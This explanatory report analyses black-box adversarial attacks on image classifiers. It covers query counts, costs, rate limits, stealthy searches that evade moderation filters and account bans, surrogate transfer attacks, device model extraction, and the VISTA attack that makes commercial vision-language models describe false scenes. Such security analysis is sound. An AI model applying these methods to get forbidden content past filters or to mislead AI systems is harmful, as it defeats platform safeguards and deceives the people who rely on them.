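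The same pattern holds for real images over a much wider range. The table gives the median L2 distances that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Wrong label sought | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | any | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | any | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
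| HopSkipJump | any | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump | chosen at random | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 6 of the 255 brightness steps. A distance of 0.84 changes each value by only about half a step, which an ordinary image file can't store accurately. The distance keeps shrinking because each gradient estimate is rough and a large image offers a huge number of directions to improve in. HopSkipJump's first 4,000 additional queries cut the median distance by 7.45, but the next 15,000 cut it by only 1.46.

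Maho and colleagues report how often SurFree succeeded within a fixed limit and budget, which is more useful for assessing a threat. They tested it with 350 ImageNet images on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

| L2 limit | Change per value if spread evenly | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 20 steps | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | about 7 steps | 44% | 57% | 73% |
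| 5 | about 3 steps | 23% | 31% | 50% |

Someone could truthfully say that 500 queries are enough for SurFree to succeed on 90% of images, or on 23%.

The starting image can also affect which adversarial example the search finds. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same picture, the runs ended at two different adversarial examples, at similar distances from the original. Because the starting image matters, Maho and colleagues used the same one for every attack in their comparison.

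Results from different papers can be hard to reconcile. For the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues report an average distance of 17.40 after 30,000 queries, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report a median of 2.71 after 20,000. The papers used different images and report different statistics, which may explain part of the gap. Pairing a query count from one paper with a distance limit from another is therefore unreliable.

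### More recent attacks

Later methods mostly refine the search for the direction with the nearest boundary. *ADBA* (2024) uses an approximate boundary distance to compare two directions, without locating the boundary precisely in either. It reports better results than four earlier attacks on six ImageNet networks.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) introduces a faster search called ARS-OPT and a version that also uses surrogate models. It reports that they outperform 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and against a model based on CLIP, a network trained on images and text together.

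*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies untargeted attacks under L2 and L-infinity limits, and *GuidedRay* (2026) studies targeted attacks, which are harder.

The lowest query count for a label-only attack comes from a comparison in *Latent Danger Zone*. RayS, which searches a restricted set of directions, succeeded on 97.55% of ImageNet images against ResNet-50, using an average of 244 queries. The attack was untargeted, ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and the average applies only to the perturbation limit used in that comparison.

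### Does NIST's figure of 1,000 queries hold?

Vassilev and colleagues cite a single paper for NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries, and they don't say which data, perturbation limit or success rate the figure refers to. The paper, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues' *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (2020), uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query based on the results of earlier ones. It deals specifically with attackers who have few queries, so it is weak evidence of what is typical.

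For untargeted score-based attacks, the figure fits the Square Attack averages on older ImageNet networks. For label-only attacks, whether it holds depends on the dataset and on how much the attack may change the image. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump kept every pixel value within 8 brightness steps of the original for around 70% of the adversarial examples. On ImageNet, its median L-infinity distance after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so it met a limit of 0.05 on fewer than half of the images. With the same number of queries and an L2 limit of 5, SurFree succeeded on 31% of ImageNet images and HopSkipJump on 9%.

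Label-only attacks can fail even on small images. MNIST images have only 784 values, yet HopSkipJump's median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 2.46. Cheng and colleagues counted an MNIST attack as successful only if the distance was below 1.5, and HopSkipJump's median didn't fall that low until between 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet need far more queries than NIST's range. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image was 71.99. That is equivalent to changing every color value by 47 brightness steps, so the image would still look heavily altered. After 20,000 queries, the median was still 10.95.

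This also explains why *Random Logit Scaling* can put label-only attacks at thousands of queries while NIST puts recent attacks below 1,000, and why both can be right. NIST's figure is reasonable for untargeted attacks that allow fairly large changes to the input, but too low for attacks that allow only small changes or aim for a particular wrong label.

For the doorbell camera, 20,000 queries would use about 56% of the battery, and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million would take more than 33 full charges. These counts give every query the same weight, an assumption that *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) challenges.

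## What does a run of queries cost the attacker and the model's owner?

To run a search, an attacker pays fees, spends time, loses accounts and risks discovery. Papers on evasion usually report only the number of queries, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice in research on copying models. That number is a fair guide to the fees but a poor guide to the time, lost accounts and risk of discovery. The queries also take up the model owner's computing time, sometimes add to a metered bill, and slow answers for other users.

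### Fees and penalties

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, separate the cost of sending any query from the extra cost of sending one that the model flags:

cost = *c* × all queries + *p* × flagged queries

A flagged query is one that the model classifies as malicious or forbidden, whether or not the classification is correct. For example, if a social media filter classifies a photo of a puppy as pornography, that photo is a flagged query. A successful adversarial example is unflagged even if it does show pornography.

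Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 queries, one a second, at $1.50 per thousand. The fees come to $15 and the queries take 2.8 hours. If the model flags half of the queries and the attacker loses a 10-cent account each time, the lost accounts add $500.

The fee in this example is realistic. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, in a version from September 2025, lists $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling pictures or checking them for explicit content, with the first 1,000 each month free, so the 10,000 queries would cost $13.50. *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, lists $1 per 1,000 images at low volumes, or $10 for the search. New AWS customers can also get up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 images at that rate. Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing* gives an example at $0.25 per 1,000, or $2.50 for the search.

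The $500 is much less certain. Few attackers would face both the fee and the penalty, because different kinds of system usually impose them. A paid image-checking service expects its customers to send forbidden images, so it charges the same for every query and *p* is close to zero. A social network charges nothing for an upload but may suspend people who post forbidden material, so *c* is close to zero but *p* is not.

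Assuming that the attacker loses an account with every flagged query is also harsh. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a Meta policy under which an account gets a one-day posting restriction after seven violations and a 30-day restriction after ten. If the attacker abandons each account after seven violations, 5,000 flagged queries require 715 accounts, which cost $71.50 at 10 cents each. In general, *p* is the price of an account divided by the number of flagged queries the attacker can make with it.

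### Time under a rate limit

A rate limit caps the number of requests a customer can send in a given period. Google Cloud's default for its Vision service is 1,800 requests a minute. For labelling, Google counts images, so an attacker can't get round the limit by packing several into one request. The limit covers a whole project (the unit in which customers organise their use of the service), including all its apps and IP addresses, so spreading the queries over several computers doesn't help either. However, each additional project has a separate quota.

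The table shows the shortest time that three searches could take under different limits. The smallest search uses about as many queries as an average Square Attack on Inception-v3, and the largest uses 1.2 million, as in the Boundary Attack.

| Limit | 200 queries | 10,000 queries | 1.2 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a minute | 50 minutes | 42 hours | 208 days |
| 60 a minute | 3.3 minutes | 2.8 hours | 14 days |
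| 1,800 a minute | 7 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 11 hours |

Many searches can't send queries as fast as the rate limit allows. Square Attack needs each answer to choose its next candidate, so if a reply takes 0.2 seconds, it can send at most 300 queries a minute. HopSkipJump can send the 100 or more random probes for one gradient estimate at the same time, but its bisection steps have to run one after another.

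### How many queries does the model flag?

An attacker trying to get a forbidden image past a filter starts with an image that the filter flags. Label-only attacks search along the decision boundary, where about half of small changes land on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, treating each picture's original label as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to bring the median distance down to the limit.

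| Attack | Limit | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8 brightness steps | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8 brightness steps | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Score-based attacks do worse by this measure. They start from the original image, so the model usually flags every query except the last. Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50 would include about 72 flagged ones. That is fewer than RayS needs, though at a looser limit. A filter that penalizes forbidden uploads is also unlikely to return the confidence scores these attacks need.

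### Trading flagged queries for ordinary ones

Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by changing how an attack finds the boundary. They borrowed the idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and try one floor at a time.

Suppose the line from a wrong-label image to the original has 1,024 steps, and the model flags every image from step 300 onwards. Bisection finds step 300 in ten queries, five of them flagged. Testing every step in order from the wrong-label end takes 300 queries, but only the last is flagged. An attacker who can accept two flagged queries can test every 32nd step until the model flags step 320, then test every step from 289 until it flags step 300. This takes 22 queries.

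This method works only for measuring the distance to the boundary. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use most of their queries to test which side of the boundary a random change lands on, and the attacker can't know in advance which tests the model will flag. The model flags about half of them, so each yes-or-no answer gives about one bit of information, and the attacker learns about two bits per flagged query. A step-by-step search over 1,024 positions gives ten bits for a single flagged query.

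OPT relies on distance measurements, so it wastes queries overall but is easy to adapt. Debenedetti and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, OPT's gradient estimates need fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's, by a factor that grows with the square of the number of input dimensions. They also built a "stealthy" version of HopSkipJump that uses OPT's gradient estimates.

RayS was easier to improve because it only has to check whether a new direction brings the boundary closer. The stealthy version stops measuring once the distance to the boundary has fallen to 90% of its previous value, often before the model has flagged anything. The table gives results on ImageNet. The rounded figures come from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report.

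| Attack | Limit | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | L-infinity of 8 steps | 244 | 84 |
| Stealthy RayS, one step at a time | L-infinity of 8 steps | 103 | about 290 |
| Stealthy RayS, large steps then small | L-infinity of 8 steps | about 140 | about 80 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 953 | 799 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | about 610 | about 1.1 million |
| Stealthy OPT | L2 of 10 | 686 | about 1.7 million |

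Under the L-infinity limit, the two-stage version of Stealthy RayS sends fewer flagged and unflagged queries than the original, so it is cheaper regardless of the penalty for a flagged query. Under the L2 limit, Stealthy HopSkipJump sends about 1.1 million more unflagged queries to avoid about 340 flagged ones. It saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 unflagged ones.

To test a real system, Debenedetti and colleagues ran both versions of RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. Rounding in ordinary image files, the only kind the detector accepts, made the search harder, and the final changes were noticeable, at a median of 32 brightness steps. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. (The paper puts the increase in total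 queries at 1.21 times, but these counts give 1.38.)

The detector itself imposed no penalty. On a social network that allowed seven violations per account, the stealthy search would use up 12 accounts and the original search would use up 25. At 10 cents per account, the stealthy search would cost $1.20 and the original $2.50, a saving that hardly justifies the effort. If each new account needed a verified phone number and took $10 in money and effort to open, the totals would be $120 and $250. The benefit of stealth therefore depends heavily on how hard the platform makes it to open an account.

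### What is the real ratio?

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter (now X) that one account can send 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. This is an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about their filters. Stealthy HopSkipJump becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 3,300, but the estimated range is too wide to show whether real platforms reach it.

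The ratio also depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. *Rewriting the Budget* considers an attacker on X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, and assumes that X suspends an account after about ten violations. Someone using an ordinary label-only attack would lose their account after about 20 posts. Stealthy HopSkipJump can send about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts. The unflagged ones would take about 400 more if the attacker opened a new account at each daily limit instead of waiting for the next day.

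In this example, a flagged query costs 240 times as much as an unflagged one because it uses up a tenth of an account instead of 1/2,400. An attacker who spread the posts over ten days could send ten times as many from each account, which would raise the ratio to 2,400. Sending a million posts from a single account would take more than a year.

An attacker can tune the attacks in *Rewriting the Budget* to any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an unflagged one. Their asymmetric search narrows an interval as bisection does, but chooses each test point according to that ratio. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, each test point is a tenth of the way from the wrong-label end of the remaining interval to the flagged end. On the 1,024-step line, the search tests steps 103, 196 and 279 without being flagged, then step 354, which the model flags.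 It finds the boundary after 12 queries.

| Search | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flagged query costs 9 and an unflagged one costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| One step at a time | 300 | 1 | 308 |
| Steps of 32, then single steps | 22 | 2 | 38 |
| Asymmetric search | 12 | 2 | 28 |

When the costs are equal, asymmetric search is the same as bisection. As the penalty grows, it becomes more like moving one step at a time. At a cost ratio of 1,000, bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as asymmetric search, according to the paper.

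The framework also changes how HopSkipJump and similar attacks estimate gradients. It moves the centre of the random probes slightly into the wrong-label region, so the model flags fewer of them. It also gives each flagged probe more weight. If the model flags one probe in ten, that probe counts nine times as much as each of the others. Attackers can therefore keep HopSkipJump's efficient estimates, which Stealthy HopSkipJump gave up.

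In tests on two networks, the new gradient estimates alone cut the median L2 distance by 27% to 50% when flagged queries cost 100 or 1,000 times as much as unflagged ones. At a cost ratio of 1,000 and a budget of 250,000 units, both changes together cut HopSkipJump's median distance from 23.72 to 12.28 on one network and from 22.46 to 10.74 on the other. These distances are still large because the budget covers fewer than 250 flagged queries. When flagged queries cost only two to five times as much, the improvements were mostly small. The calculations assume that the decision boundary is nearly flat around each probe, which may not hold for every model.

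### The risk of discovery

An attacker who pays the fees and keeps the accounts can still fail if someone notices the altered image or the website changes it. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested three score-based attacks (SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack) and a new attack of their own, ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE estimates slopes for a sample of pixel values, then blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together. Each attack altered pictures of cats until a classifier labelled them "dog".

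They compressed the images as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, and counted an image as surviving if its "dog" score fell by less than 0.05. They also trained a detector for each attack to tell altered images from clean ones by their patterns of fine and coarse detail. The detector's score in the table is the probability that it rates a random altered image as more likely to be altered than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Finally, they asked 127 people to rate how visibly altered each picture was.

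| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Detector's score | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 9% |
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 63% |

An attack's query count doesn't measure how easily its images are spotted or whether they still work after compression. Square Attack needs among the fewest queries, but most people and the detector could easily spot its images. SimBA-DCT's images were the hardest for people to spot, but almost none of them still fooled the model after compression.

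Panebianco and colleagues also report that ECLIPSE succeeded after compression in 89% of cases, but they counted every image whose score fell by less than 0.3 as a success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the "dog" score passes 0.5, so an image that loses 0.2 may well be classified as a "cat" again. The 18.7% figure is therefore a safer guide. An attacker could probably do better by continuing the search beyond 0.5 or by compressing each candidate before sending it, but the study tested neither method.

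ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, or about $12 at $1.50 per thousand. If each finished image had the same 18.7% chance of surviving compression, the attacker would need to make five or six on average to get one that survived, which would take about 43,500 queries and cost $65. That is still a trivial sum, but the extra queries give the owner more chances to notice a spike in traffic or a series of near-identical images.

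These results come from small tests under favourable conditions. The classifier was the researchers' own network with 12 classes, not a live service, and each attack produced 150 images for the compression and detection tests. The researchers also gave the detector examples of the attack it had to detect, which a real owner might not have. People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every picture, including the unaltered ones, so the survey partly measured suspicion.

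### Computing costs for the owner

The owner's computing costs for a search are usually small. AWS charges $4 for each hour a custom image model is available, and in one of its examples, a model processes 440,000 images in 44 hours. At that rate, 10,000 queries take one hour and cost the owner $4. If the model is already running and has spare capacity, the queries add nothing to the bill, because AWS charges for the hour whether or not any images arrive.

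A company that sells access to its model may profit from an attack. The attacker pays $13.50 to $15 for the 10,000 queries, which could easily be more than the company spends on computing the answers. The harm to the owner comes mainly from what the attacker does with the finished adversarial example.

### Delay to other users

A search can also slow the service for everyone else. The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles requests in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random times, take varying amounts of time to process and come in more slowly than the server can handle them, the average time from request to answer is:

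average time = 1/(capacity − load)

A server with a capacity of 10 requests a second and a load of 6 takes 0.25 seconds on average to answer a request, including processing time. At a load of 9, it takes 1 second. This 50% increase in load makes the service four times slower because the spare capacity falls from 4 requests a second to 1.

With a capacity of 10 queries a second and a load of 6, an attacker who adds one query a second raises the average response time from 0.25 to 0.33 seconds, which few people would notice. At a load of 9, the extra query uses up the spare capacity and the queue keeps growing. On a server with a capacity of 1,000 and a load of 600, it raises the average only from 2.500 to 2.506 milliseconds, so the attacker's search is hard to notice among the normal traffic.

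The share of spare capacity that the attacker uses matters more than the total number of queries. Using a tenth of it lengthens the average response time by 11%, half doubles it, and nine-tenths makes it ten times longer. An attacker who spreads a search of 10,000 queries over a day sends about one every nine seconds, while one who runs it at Google Cloud's default limit sends 30 a second. Inputs that take the model longer to process would also reduce the server's capacity, so the attacker would need fewer of them to cause the same slowdown.

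Many evasion searches limit their own effect on other users because the attacker waits for each answer before sending the next query. Such a search never has more than one query in the queue, and it slows down when the server does. Under the queue model's assumptions, one such search can at most double the average time for other users. An attacker who only wants to overload the server has no reason to wait and can keep adding queries.

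HopSkipJump falls between these cases when it sends its probes together. If 100 probes reach a server that handles 10 a second, the next customer waits about ten seconds longer. An evasion search therefore seriously threatens availability only when the server is small or nearly full, or when the attacker sends large batches or runs many searches at once.

### Running up a metered bill

Large cloud services can add servers as traffic grows, which prevents delays but may increase the owner's bill. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker sends requests in order to make the owner pay for them. This works best when the attacker pays nothing, for example when a website accepts free uploads and sends each one to a paid image-checking service.

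At 1,800 images a minute, an attacker could send such a website 2.59 million images a day. At Google Cloud's labelling prices, the website would owe about $3,900 for the first day and about $80,000 for 30 days, after the discount for large volumes. An evasion search of 10,000 queries would add at most $15, which the owner would hardly notice. One day of the denial-of-wallet attack would send as many images as 259 such searches.

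Doorbell cameras that rely on a cloud service can have the same problem. AWS gives the example of a company with 1,000 home cameras, each of which detects motion about seven times a day and sends ten seconds of video for analysis each time. At $0.00817 a minute, the company pays $285.95 a month. If an attacker kept one camera sending video continuously for 30 days, that camera alone would cost the company about $353. The attacker would need only constant movement in front of the lens, and the attack would also drain the camera's battery.

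### What rate limits do to both sides

A rate limit protects the owner's budget by capping the number of requests. In the Google forum post *Vision API quota/budget limit and API key help*, a developer wanted a monthly spending limit and planned to allow four requests a minute, or at most 178,560 in a 31-day month. At $1.50 per thousand after the free allowance, the bill could not exceed about $266.

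However, such a limit can make it easier to block the service. Google Cloud rejects most requests above the quota, and all users of an app share the quota of its project. If the limit is four requests a minute, an attacker who sends four a minute could use the whole quota. The developer's bill would stay predictable, but the app would stop working for everyone else. Google Cloud also lets owners set a lower quota for each user, which protects the service better as long as the attacker can't easily pretend to be many users.

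A rate limit mostly makes evasion attackers take longer or pay for more accounts. It seriously hinders searches that need a million queries, but not the most efficient ones. Even at four requests a minute, a search of 200 queries takes 50 minutes, and a stricter limit would also block customers who want to check a few photos.

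## How do attackers get by with few queries, or none?

An attacker can avoid most queries by searching for a deceptive image on a different model. An image that fools a model on the attacker's own computer often fools the target too, which researchers call transfer. To get a model to search on, the attacker can train a stand-in on the target's outputs, download models that other people have trained, or buy a device that contains the target model.

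### Training a surrogate

Suppose the doorbell camera returns only labels, and its toy model returns "person" when 2*a* − *b* is zero or more. The attacker sends four inputs and gets "person" for (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and "no person" for (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The attacker trains a surrogate to reproduce these labels. Many rules fit them, and training might produce one that returns "person" when 3*a* − 2*b* is zero or more.

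The surrogate misclassifies some inputs, but the attacker can compute its gradient, (3, −2), without sending another query. The nearest point to (1, 0.5) on the surrogate's boundary is (0.54, 0.81), which is 0.555 away. The target still returns "person" there, so this example doesn't transfer. If the attacker continues in the same direction to a distance of 0.7, they reach (0.42, 0.89), where the target returns "no person".

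The surrogate's gradient points about 7 degrees away from the target's. If the target's boundary is flat and the direction is off by an angle θ, the attacker has to move the input 1/cos θ times the shortest distance to cross it. An error of 7 degrees adds less than 1% to the distance. An error of 60 degrees doubles it, but the attack can still work if the perturbation limit is generous. A rough surrogate can therefore work well, provided the attacker perturbs the input by the full amount allowed instead of stopping at the surrogate's boundary.

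Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates for image classifiers in this way:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
4. Copy every input, shifting each pixel by a fixed step according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. This doubles the set.
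5. Send the new inputs to the target and train again, for several rounds.

The shifted copies concentrate the queries where the surrogate's output changes most. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the inputs instead, the surrogates failed to learn. After training a surrogate, the researchers used one gradient step on it to alter each image, raising or lowering every pixel by the full limit.

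Their first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded the set to 6,400. The surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial images made with it. When they started from 150 digits in a public dataset instead, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of the adversarial images.

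They then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression, a much simpler method, as the surrogate. The table gives the share of altered digits that each target misclassified.

| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
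| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

For the row with 2,000 queries, Papernot and colleagues stopped doubling the set after a few rounds and shifted only a random sample of the inputs. They also periodically reversed the direction of the shift. Ten rounds of doubling would turn 100 inputs into 102,400, but with sampling, three rounds of doubling and seven rounds that each add 400 inputs produce only 3,600.

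NIST's taxonomy describes these queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues used only labels. Amazon's service returned probabilities, and they threw them away.

The high success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The images were small grey digits, and the researchers had trained the target models themselves by uploading a public dataset. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits readable but obviously altered. The Amazon and Google models also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack didn't cause every error.

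### When a surrogate saves queries

An attacker needs many queries to train a surrogate model but almost none to use it afterwards. Papernot and colleagues trained one with 800 queries and then used it to make 10,000 adversarial examples. Square Attack, which searches directly, averages 73 queries per image against ResNet-50, so 800 queries would cover about 11 images. An attacker who needs only one adversarial example may do better with direct search.

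Harder tasks require more queries up front. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues began with 500 or 1,000 colour images and doubled the set six times, to get 32,000 or 64,000 inputs. The resulting examples fooled the target 64% to 69% of the time. With 32,000 queries, an attacker could instead run more than 430 direct searches at 73 queries each.

A surrogate for evasion can still take much less work to build than a faithful copy of the model. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish three measures of a stolen model. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, and transferability is how often an adversarial example that fools the copy also fools the target. Someone selling a copy needs accuracy, while an evasion attacker needs only transferability. In the traffic sign tests, a surrogate with 60% accuracy produced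 examples that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy.

### Attacks that never query the target

If someone has already trained similar models, the attacker may not need any labels from the target. Several groups have crafted adversarial examples on an ensemble of public models and sent only the finished inputs to the target. An ensemble helps because a change that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

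*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies this approach to commercial models that take an image and reply in text. The attacker wants the model to describe a chosen scene that isn't in the picture. The paper's method, VISTA, first covers parts of the picture and queries an open-source model about what remains, using both neutral questions and questions that suggest the false scene. It records where covering the picture changes the replies most, then alters mainly those areas, using gradients from a set of open models.

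In one version, the attacker sends nothing to the commercial model until the altered picture is finished. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of up to 93% this way across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the other version, the attacker sends the covered pictures to the commercial model itself, and the success rate rises to as much as 97%. The changes were small, with a reported signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of less than about 8 brightness steps per value.

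Querying the target therefore seems to have added little. But both percentages are best results, not averages, and come from the researchers who designed the method. Success was also harder to judge than whether a classifier returned a particular label, because an attack counted as successful if the reply agreed in meaning with the false scene.

### Why transfer works, and when it fails

Models trained for the same task tend to learn partly overlapping decision boundaries. NIST cites several papers that found this overlap both among ordinary inputs and in the directions that adversarial changes exploit. Some researchers have found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and that work on networks with different designs. According to Demontis and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, how well an attack transfers from a surrogate model to its target depends mainly on how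 vulnerable the target already is and how complex the surrogate is. These findings are about attacks that cause wrong answers, and don't show whether sponge examples transfer.

Larger changes to the input can make adversarial examples much more likely to transfer. In one of Papernot and colleagues' tests on digits, 22% of the examples transferred when each pixel could change by 0.25, and 85% did at 0.5. A transfer rate, like a query count, is therefore hard to interpret without a perturbation limit.

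The surrogate's architecture also matters, though Papernot and colleagues call its effect limited. At a limit of 0.4, examples from a surrogate with the same architecture as the target transferred 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other architectures. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing the target's architecture.

Even when an example transfers, the attacker may not get the specific wrong label they want. As Papernot and colleagues raised the limit, MetaMind's model increasingly labelled the altered digits as 4 or 8, whatever the original digit. At 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8. This would suit an attacker who wants any error, but not one who needs a 3 to pass for a 7.

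Transfer can also fail because the target has learned to handle such changes. In adversarial training, the model's owner generates adversarial examples during training and gives the model the correct labels for them. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on changes of 0.15 and another on changes of 0.3, then attacked both with changes of 0.3 or more.

| Size of changes in training | Size of changes in attack | Success using the target's own gradients | Success using a surrogate |
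|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first two rows, the surrogate attack did better than the white-box attack. Training on small changes had made the target's own gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples, and the surrogate's gradients still pointed towards them. Training on changes of 0.3 almost eliminated adversarial examples of that size, so neither attack worked, but this training gave much less protection against slightly larger changes.

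Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy find that two commercial models that interpret images may give the same description of a photograph while relying on different parts of it. An attacker who uses the surrogate to guess which parts matter can therefore use most of the allowed perturbation on areas the target largely ignores.

### A copy in the attacker's hands

An attacker who buys the same doorbell camera as the victim avoids most of these mismatches, because the two cameras probably run the same model. If the camera works offline, the attacker also pays no fees and has no account to lose, so they have no reason to use a stealthy search.

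Attackers can run the camera from a charger, so the energy costs them almost nothing. At 1 joule per query, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would use a third of a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents. Time is a bigger constraint. At one query a second, the Boundary Attack would take two weeks, while HopSkipJump's 20,000 queries would take less than six hours.

An attacker who buys the device can skip the search if they can extract the model from it. If an app stores its model in an ordinary file, anyone who downloads the app can get the architecture and parameters, then compute an exact gradient without sending any queries.

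Encrypting the file makes this harder, but an attacker who owns the device can also use side channels. Oliynyk and colleagues describe attacks that measure a device's power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing or memory cache activity while the model runs. These measurements can reveal the model's architecture or parameters. The architecture alone would help the attacker choose a surrogate whose adversarial examples transfer well.

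In a security exercise against a Microsoft service, a red team also prepared its attack offline. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the team obtained the target model and data and used them to craft adversarial examples, so it didn't have to query the live service to search for them. It then submitted the examples to the live service, first to check that they worked and then to carry out the attack.

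### Does compression or variation between devices protect the model?

Makers of phones and cameras often quantise their machine learning models, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. This rounding shifts the decision boundary slightly, so an attacker who has the full-precision version has a slightly different boundary from the one on the victim's device.

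Suppose the full-precision toy model computes 1.9*a* − 1.1*b* and the device rounds this to 2*a* − *b*. The nearest boundary point for the full model is (0.47, 0.81), which the rounded model still labels "person". Moving another 0.1 in the same direction gives (0.38, 0.86), which both models label "no person". Rounding can defeat an example that sits right at the full model's boundary, but an attacker who hasn't used up the perturbation limit can compensate by moving the example further.

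Research on language models also suggests that quantisation preserves most of what a model has learned. In *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) used versions of Qwen, a family of language models, compressed for phones and other small devices. They scored each model's replies by similarity to reference text. Quantising a 7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits lowered its score only from 84.5 to 84.3.

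CLIQ is meant to copy a larger model's behaviour into a smaller one with at most 1,000 queries. Because many ordinary questions overlap, it groups a pool of questions by meaning and has a strong language model write representative questions for each group. The attacker sends these to the larger model and trains the smaller one on the replies.

A copy with 1.7 billion parameters, trained using 1,000 queries, scored 84.4 with CLIQ and 78.0 with ordinary questions. In a separate test with 100 to 400 queries, CLIQ improved quickly up to about 300 and then levelled off. Ding and colleagues conclude that quantisation alone gives little protection against copying.

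The scores are less impressive than they look. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scores about 81 without copying anything, so CLIQ gained roughly three points, and training on ordinary questions seems to have made the model worse. The scores also measure only text similarity, so they don't show whether an adversarial input crafted on the copy would fool the original.

Ding and colleagues assume a small query budget because each reply takes time and energy on the device. That assumption is realistic for someone who briefly borrows a phone, but an attacker who owns one can leave it plugged in. If each reply takes ten seconds, the phone can answer 8,640 queries a day.

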